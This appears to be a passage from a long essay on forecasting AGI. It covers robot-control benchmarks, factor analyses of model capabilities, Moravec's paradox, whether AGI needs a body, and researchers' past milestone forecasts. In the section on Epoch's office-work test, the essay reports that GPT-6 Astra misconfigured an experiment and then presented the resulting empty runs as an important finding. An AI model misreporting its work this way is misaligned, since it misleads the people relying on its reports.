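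Controlling a new body is a different test, because the same command moves a different arm differently. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a DeepMind successor to Gato that its developers evaluated on 141 variations of its training tasks, then adapted to a type of arm it had never controlled. The new arm had a three-fingered hand instead of a two-fingered gripper, and after 1,000 demonstrations RoboCat picked up gears with it 86% of the time. Later models need less data to adapt. According to The Robot Report, DeepMind says that a version of Gemini Robotics small enough to run on the robot itself adapts to a new body with a few hours of data. DeepMind also says that movements Gemini Robotics 1.5 learned on one robot can work on others.

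In July 2026 the company extended this to a whole humanoid, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced. The figures that DeepMind reported, which Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects, are uneven:

| Task for the Apollo humanoid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
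| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb results show how much a small change in a task can affect performance. Unscrewing a bulb only requires gripping and turning it, but screwing one in requires lining up the threads first, and a slight error in alignment makes the rest of the attempt fail.

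### Language models at the controls

In September 2026, a different kind of system, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, began to do well at controlling robot arms. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, connected it to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes, and after five rounds it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody had trained Astra specifically for the arm, and *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as a surprising by-product of the model's improved spatial reasoning. In another demonstration, researchers gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it used an arm to do the same task on the first try.

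In these tests, the model works out from camera images where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles that will put it there. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When someone had it control the legs of a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model was too slow.

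Researchers at Anthropic also found that performance depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. So a language model's success with a robot is partly due to the controller, whose contribution doesn't count on a strict reading of the milestone.

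Even so, general models have improved quickly. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has a benchmark of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts, and tied a knot in a rope.

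Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots. If the recent pace continued, the leading system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year. But three months is a short period on which to base a one-year projection, particularly when two model releases account for so much of the change.

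### Two results from November 2026

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model so far. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. It also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container, with a 96% success rate.

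凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long each took or the speed of the line. The number of trials matters because a robot with a true success rate of only 85% would succeed in at least 24 of 25 attempts (96%) about 9% of the time, but would have practically no chance of succeeding in at least 960 of 1,000.

The test also covered only one job. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the model and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. That is much less time than the years Deep Blue's engineers spent, but it is still human work for a particular task. Two models shared the job, with Gemini Robotics ER keeping track of the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands. The result shows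 that robots built this way may soon be useful in factories, but not that one model can learn whatever job it meets.

The other result, by contrast, covers many different tasks but involves no physical robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

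GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and those three tasks accounted for 30 of its successes. Every model tested could also walk to a goal without disturbing the packages on the way. But in 90 episodes, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Adding on an abacus while failing at laundry is an example of Moravec's paradox, the tendency for tasks that are easy for people to be hard for machines.

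The simulator leaves out much of what makes robots fail, such as worn motors, slippery surfaces and cloth that moves unpredictably. Ten episodes per task is also a small sample. A robot with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about one time in twenty.

### Where these systems stand on the scale

| System | Tasks | Step reached | What keeps it from a higher step |
|---|---|---|---|
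| Gato | Games, captions, chat and a robot arm | 3 | Transfer was mixed, and mostly between similar tasks |
| RT-2 | Questions about pictures and simple robot tasks | 4 | No new motions without new robot data |
| π0.5 | Household chores | 4 | New rooms, but few new kinds of task |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | More than 200 manipulation tasks | At least 3 | Weeks of extra training for the factory job, and a second model to manage it |
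| GPT-6.2 Astra | Language, vision and robot control | 4 where it does well, with signs of 5 | Software or another controller may handle the joints, and practice may explain only part of the success |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest to place. Its notes from five practice episodes come close to what step 5 requires, since the weights don't change and people supply very little. But a final score doesn't separate what a model learned in practice from what it could already do, and outsiders don't know how much robot material was in its training data. Artificial Analysis also gave the models only a goal for each task, as a test of step 6 should. In the chess task, for example, a model had to find the checkmate and then move the piece. Failure at an ordinary task like laundry shows that this is still far from the general ability step 6 describes.

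Movement is therefore in roughly the same position as face recognition in the perception half of the milestone. One set of weights can control movement along with other tasks, but not yet as well as the median adult, who can reliably load a dishwasher. Companies have a strong incentive to close this gap, unlike the one in face recognition, so its persistence is stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

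### Data, touch and reliability

Robot data is scarce because someone usually has to make it. The recordings used to train Whisper were already on the web, and they lasted nearly 70 times as long as π0's robot data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, roboticist Benjie Holson says the standard method is for a person to steer the robot through a task hundreds of times and then train a model on the recordings. Language models could ease the shortage if knowledge from the web can replace these demonstrations. Based on results so far, web knowledge can replace them for deciding where a robot's hand should go, but much less for handling what happens when the hand touches something.

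Holson expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but found that Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone, with more demonstrations. This is evidence against touch being strictly necessary, but a robot that could feel a key catch on the edge of a lock might need far fewer demonstrations. Touch would matter most for tasks like the puzzle piece and the light bulb.

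Speed is a separate obstacle for language models. *Robot-Use Agents* reports that the models' slow reasoning and internet connections cause long delays between commands, and warns that such control may be less reliable than established robotic systems where safety matters. A robot can paint a bridge despite delays of a few seconds, but it can't recover its balance that slowly. Faster chips and smaller models would help. A separate controller for quick reactions would too, though that again means using more than one model.

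A success rate that sounds high can also be too low for real work. If a robot handled one bracket a minute at 96%, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Long tasks are harder because every step has to succeed. A job with 20 steps, each with an independent 96% chance of success, would succeed only 44% of the time. To reach 90% for the whole job, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

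Robots can avoid some of this by noticing a failure and trying again. If the robot could retry each step once, with the same 96% chance of success, it would complete the 20-step job 97% of the time. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported progress on this with π*0.6, a model that learned from its own attempts and from human corrections as well as from demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, the additional training more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. But a retry helps only if the robot can tell that something went wrong and the mistake can be undone, so it wouldn't help if the robot had dropped and broken a glass.

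## Does skill at perception and control go with general ability?

The milestone is a sign of AGI only if a system that can perceive and move probably has most other human abilities too, or will get them soon. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

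### How to find a common factor

Factor analysis is a way to find out whether a few hidden quantities could account for many test scores. Suppose six models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Year | Faces | Speech | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| E | 2026 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
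| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

The first step is to put the tests on a common scale so that each counts equally. The next is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which here is 0.97 every time. Software then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. When all the correlations are equal, the share it captures is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

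where k is the number of tests and r is the correlation. Here that is (1 + 2 × 0.97) ÷ 3, or 98%, so one number per model would convey almost everything in the table. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that several studies of AI use instead.) In people, a single general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

The common factor comes entirely from the gap between the 2023 and 2026 models. Among the three models from 2023, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5, so a model that does better on one tends to do worse on the others. The same is true of the three from 2026. Developers improved all three skills between those years, but they might have done it by one method or by three, so the common factor isn't evidence that recognising faces and planning draw on the same ability.

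### Studies of AI models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people. But three factors (comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to predict the next word) described the scores better than a single factor did. Larger models tended to be better at all three. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so some kinds of training may improve one ability while weakening another.

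Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models and 12 tests, and found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, because many of them measure much the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies disagree on the number of factors partly because their tests leave out many relevant abilities.

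The 2023 study and Ilić and Gignac's used only text, so neither can show whether skill at perception and movement goes with other abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closer to testing this. It uses an index that combines 39 benchmarks, including one on understanding videos, one on simple physics in pictures and several in which a model operates a computer through its screen. None of the benchmarks involves robots. One component accounted for about half the variation in scores. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

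The second-largest component in the 2025 analysis was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and relatively poor at the video test, the physics test and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If this pattern is real, perception and on-screen control were slightly separate skills even among general models.

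Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a large common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The milestone would be good evidence in the deep world, but in the contingent world, success with faces and movement would show only that someone had funded work on those abilities.

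Time causes the same problem in real data as in the invented table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. To address this, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models from different periods separately. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. This drop would fit a split between reasoning and recall, although four models are far too few to confirm it. Scale is another possible cause of a common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that standard factor models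 wrongly treat a language model's scale as a capability.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. These studies compared language models, which can attempt every task. A sample that also included AlphaZero, a specialised face recogniser and a factory robot would show much weaker correlations, because each of those is excellent at one thing and can't attempt the others. A common factor among general models therefore supports the milestone only from step 3 of the scale upwards, where one set of weights does all the tasks, and not when four networks learned the four skills separately.

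### Leading on every test without matching people

A common factor describes how models rank against one another but doesn't measure how capable they are. Six-year-olds' test scores also share a common factor, though their abilities are well below an adult's. To compare models with people, *A Definition of AGI* scores them on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

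| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, roughly as one would expect if the abilities shared a common factor. But vision and hearing did not improve ahead of the other abilities. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and writing but less than half the points for vision. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. A factor analysis of models like these would not reveal that weakness, because a test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with anything.

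The profile is more than a year old, and the newest models would do better on much of it. Memory may have changed least. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from repeatedly playing the same complex board game.

### Unfamiliar games and office work

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in Chollet's series of tests and comes close to step 5 of the scale. A model plays grid games it has never seen, without instructions, and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on that setup,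 according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. At its highest setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than models even after models could finish the games.

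The scores also show how far apart two similar-looking abilities can be. The earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use still puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from examples. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists for 2026:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
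| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the still puzzles, but Sonnet scores 28 times as high on the games. Differences in setup could explain part of this gap but probably not most of it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that better settings about tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Skill at still puzzles therefore didn't guarantee skill at acting, even though both tests came from the same designers and used coloured grids.

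ARC-AGI-3 requires very little perception, because the model receives each screen as text. Its games also have fixed rules and clear endings. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's success as AGI. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, so a system built for the contest may do about as well as a general one.

Ordinary office work has neither fixed rules nor clear endings. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design and research planning. Each model got about as much information as a new employee, and one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would still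 have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard either. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index. They also took the top two places in the simulated humanoid test, with Astra first. So the models with the most general ability were also the best at controlling a robot, which supports the milestone. But of these two, the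 one that controlled the robot better did worse at office work. Two models are a tiny sample, and the comparison suggests only that skill at control is a rough guide to other abilities.

### Moravec's paradox

The milestone also seems to assume that machines will learn to see and move before they can do what the most educated people do. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed the opposite in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already do well at intelligence tests and draughts, he wrote, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined those skills for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. On this account, people find walking easier than logic because they are much better equipped for it.

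The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026. He says that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including those in the two corners of this table that AI researchers rarely discuss:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
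| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers find tasks that are easy for both people and machines too dull to mention, and tasks that are hard for both too hopeless to work on. The remaining tasks make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for machines.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which is easy for people and has been hard for machines, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the rest. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but they needed faster chips.

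This is a good argument against a law that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, the fact that any child can recognise a face and pick up a cup gives forecasters no reason to expect machines to do so either before or after they do advanced mathematics.

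### Proofs before laundry

In 2026 AI was much better at mathematics than at physical control. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and an expert committee accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. In the same month, none of the models in the humanoid test could put laundry into a simulated washing machine.

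Perception and movement, which Moravec treated together, have progressed very differently. Machines reached roughly human accuracy on ordinary speech and photographs years before they proved major theorems, but they still can't move reliably. Within control, choosing what to do next has been much easier for recent models than doing it with a hand. Epoch AI has a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that a model plays by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

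Narayanan offers an explanation that fits this pattern better than Moravec's. He suggests that AI becomes very good at tasks where it can make millions of attempts and get quick, accurate feedback on each. A program can check a proof step by step or determine who won a game. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether an experiment is well designed, and real robots can't practice as easily as AlphaZero could. By this account, the important division is between tasks that allow this kind of practice and tasks that don't, and perception and reasoning each include both. Narayanan also argued that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, but the proofs have made that hard to maintain for mathematics. His doubts about open-ended research have held up better, as the experiment with the missing answers illustrates.

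Skill at movement therefore can't serve as an early milestone on the way to high-level reasoning. A forecaster who waited for competent robots before taking AI seriously would have had no warning of the proofs.

### Does AGI need a body?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, is the best-known defender of the view that intelligence must develop from sensing and acting. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that a system's ideas must be grounded in the physical world. Like Moravec, he noted how long perception and movement took to evolve, and inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. If he is right, the milestone is necessary for AGI and close to sufficient.

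The case that skill at perception and control is enough for general ability is weak. A dog recognises faces, responds to some speech, sees well and moves better than any robot, yet it can't do most of what people do with their minds. Abstract thought appeared in one lineage, and many animals with good eyes and limbs never developed it, even though, by Moravec's dates, it took only the last 0.01% of the time since the senses began to evolve.

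It is harder to judge whether general ability requires skill at perception and control. The proofs came from systems without bodies, which is strong evidence that advanced reasoning doesn't require one. Brooks's supporters can reply that these systems got their grounding from text written by people who do have bodies. That may be true, but it would still mean that a machine can reason well using other people's experience. Children born with severe paralysis can also grow up with normal intelligence. But they have senses, and brains that evolved in moving animals, so this shows only that an individual can learn without moving much.

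LeCun's position is less demanding. He thinks AI needs a learned model of the physical world, and that text carries too little information to teach one. A machine might learn most of such a model from video, so on this view seeing is essential but skilled movement may not be. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence against him. During the games it kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next, and ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. But a small grid with fixed rules is much easier to describe in symbols than a wet towel, and LeCun would expect the failures with laundry.

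On the other side, *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out touch and motor skills because it aims to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That choice doesn't follow from psychology, since the version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) includes touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination among its 16 broad abilities. But the choice is reasonable if the question is when machines will be able to do cognitive work. The errors that Epoch AI found in its models' work, such as misreading failed runs or crowding a chart, have no obvious connection with lacking a body.

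The view that cognitive work is enough is therefore better supported, at least for definitions like Morris and colleagues' that don't require physical tasks. On this view, AGI doesn't need to be able to move, though it must still see and hear. Reaching the milestone also isn't enough for AGI, because a system could have all four skills and still be unable to store a new memory.

Even if AGI did need a body, movement might be the last thing to arrive rather than the first. A requirement that developers meet only in the final year gives no warning five years ahead. The earlier invented example can show how much this matters. The forecaster starts at 10% and gives the milestone a 0.15 chance of appearing if AGI is not near. The views differ in the chance they give it if AGI is near:

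| View | Chance of the milestone if AGI is near | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a body, and bodily skills come early | 0.9 | 40% | 1% |
| The original example | 0.6 | 31% | 5% |
| Cognitive work is enough, and movement may come late | 0.4 | 23% | 7% |

No single set of weights has been shown to do all four tasks as well as an ordinary adult, so the last column applies to anyone who requires that. Someone who agrees with Brooks should treat the unreliability of today's robots as strong evidence that AGI is not near. Someone who thinks cognitive work is enough for AGI should lower the forecast only slightly.

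## Which milestones have been proposed, and what followed when they were reached?

From 2011 to 2013, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers to ask whether they could think of any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Eight of the replies show how little the researchers agreed.

| Researcher | Milestone | When human-level AI would be 50% likely |
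|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | A machine learns a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfers what it learns between them | 2028 |
| Hector Levesque | A machine reads as well as a ten-year-old | No estimate |
| Tim Finin | A machine passes a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation | In 100 years |
| Brandon Rohrer | None, but a robot that learns from experience in complex, unstructured surroundings might be 20 years ahead of human-level AI | 2052 |
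| Nils Nilsson | No single one | 2050 |
| David Plaisted | It depends on how many capabilities interact | No estimate |
| Peter Bentley | It would take too many advances to describe | No estimate |
| Pat Hayes | None exist | Rejected the question |

Only Legg, Levesque and Finin named a milestone that met Kruel's terms, and none of the eight mentioned recognising faces or transcribing speech. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought AGI would need many technologies, each with its own milestones, because human intelligence combines so many abilities. Hayes objected to the idea of a human "level" because, he wrote, machines were already better than people in some ways and worse in others. He expected slow, steady progress, with no single breakthrough that would solve the problem.

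The sample was small and skewed. In one round, eleven more researchers declined to answer or didn't want Kruel to publish their answers under their names. One of them thought AI was stuck and would stay stuck until a thinker comparable to Newton or Einstein came along, though in the meantime it might get good at predicting which films people want to watch. The later set of questions that Gyrodiot reproduces no longer includes one about milestones.

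Levesque's milestone is the one that has most clearly been reached. GPT-4 scored six out of ten for reading and writing in 2023, and GPT-5 scored ten in 2025, where ten is the ability of a well-educated adult. A ten-year-old would score below ten, so machines probably passed his test around 2023. His five-year period would then end in 2028.

DQN had met much of the first half of Legg's milestone by 2015, when it learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it transferred nothing between them. Gato played many games with one set of weights, but its earlier training didn't help it learn a new Atari game. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar grid games efficiently in 2026, though it received each screen as text. No system has clearly met the whole milestone, and people could argue for years about how many games make a "really wide range".

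Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 also partly meets Rohrer's robot milestone, since it improved at physical tasks in 2025 by learning partly from its own attempts. By his reckoning, human-level AI would then arrive in about 2045, slightly earlier than the date he gave Kruel.

### Legg's proto-AGI

Legg's forecast of 31 December 2011 is closer to the claim about faces, speech, sight and movement. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language. It would learn essentially all of these abilities rather than have them programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

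By the end of 2019, programs had learned each of the four abilities separately, but nobody had built a system that combined them. Legg was wrong that one would exist by then, though he was roughly right about what the technology would allow, since a determined team could perhaps have built one.

Some readers of the forecast later said that Gato had fulfilled it in 2022. That is generous, because Gato could not process sound and did poorly even on simple new problems such as stacking blocks of different colours. Google's Gemini handled speech, pictures and text with one set of weights in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had adapted it to robots by 2025. The full list therefore probably came true between December 2023 and 2025, four to six years late. Legg required only basic abilities, so today's models can meet the forecast even though they have trouble with laundry.

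### Two decades of the same date

Legg has also forecast AGI itself since about 2000, and his dates have hardly moved.

| When he made it | What he forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 to 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | The same | Most likely 2025, average 2028, 90% range from 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, for Kruel | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
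| 31 December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, average 2028 |
| Late 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

The last row comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, and the row before it comes from The Decoder. Legg's average in 2009 was later than his most likely year because he thought AGI might well arrive in the 2030s.

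In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) explained that he expected steady gains in supercomputer speed to leave algorithms as the remaining obstacle. Neuroscientists told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was the hard part, and he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to fill its role. He named several candidates, such as deep belief networks. None became the basis of today's general models, but the transformer appeared in 2017, within his ten years.

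A reader, Carl Shulman, objected to the 90% range. He pointed out that other people with similar knowledge had very different expectations, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so confident. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this group might have been unrepresentative. This was a weak answer, but the forecast has not yet been proved wrong because its range still has ten years left.

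Keeping the same date for so long required him to change his mind. In 2011 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If he spread the extra 40 points evenly over those ten years, he gave it a 38% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. When it didn't, only 12 of the remaining 62 points fell between 2026 and 2028, so the passage of time alone should have cut his chance of AGI by 2028 to about 19%. He still said 50%. To do so, he must have treated the progress he had seen as about four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. Part of the difference may be that "minimal AGI" is an easier target than what he had in mind in 2011.

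### Tests of arrival and signs of approach

Some well-known tests can't give five years' warning, because a machine that passed them would more or less be an AGI. Nilsson's 2005 employment test measures how many human jobs machines can do. He rephrased Kruel's question about dates in terms of jobs. He estimated a 10% chance that AI could do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100.

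The result depends on how testers count the jobs. Suppose there are ten occupations and half of all workers are nurses. A machine that could do every job except nursing would score 90% by occupation but 50% by worker. The list of jobs also changes as machines take over some and people move into new ones. Still, the test measures what most people want to know, and no current system is close to passing it by either method.

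Wozniak's coffee test is narrower, and a robot that passed it could still be very bad at mathematics. Robots have tidied kitchens in homes they had never seen, but none has shown that it can reliably find what it needs and make coffee in any kitchen. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" because he thinks the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI. Hassabis's "Einstein Test" is the most demanding. It would require a system that knew only the physics of 1911 to work out general relativity, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Most people would fail it, so a machine could fail it and still be an AGI by most definitions.

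In 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested watching for earlier signs, which he called "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of gas. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning problems, a job that humans still did almost entirely themselves. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, within areas their operators have chosen, and AI systems do a growing share of AI research. There has been progress on at least two of his signs, but they don't indicate how many years away artificial general intelligence is.

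Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in 2021. They would ask experts from several fields which abilities AI still lacked and which of these would make others possible, then draw a diagram with an arrow from each ability to those it supports. The best warning signs are the abilities that support many others.

As an invented example, suppose experts think that a machine with a good long-term memory could learn a job while doing it, run a project for months and get to know its colleagues. Memory would then have three arrows, one to each of these abilities. If better face recognition would help only with getting to know colleagues, it would have one arrow. Progress in memory would therefore be the better sign, however impressive the face recognition was. Flexible memory was one of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples.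 In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

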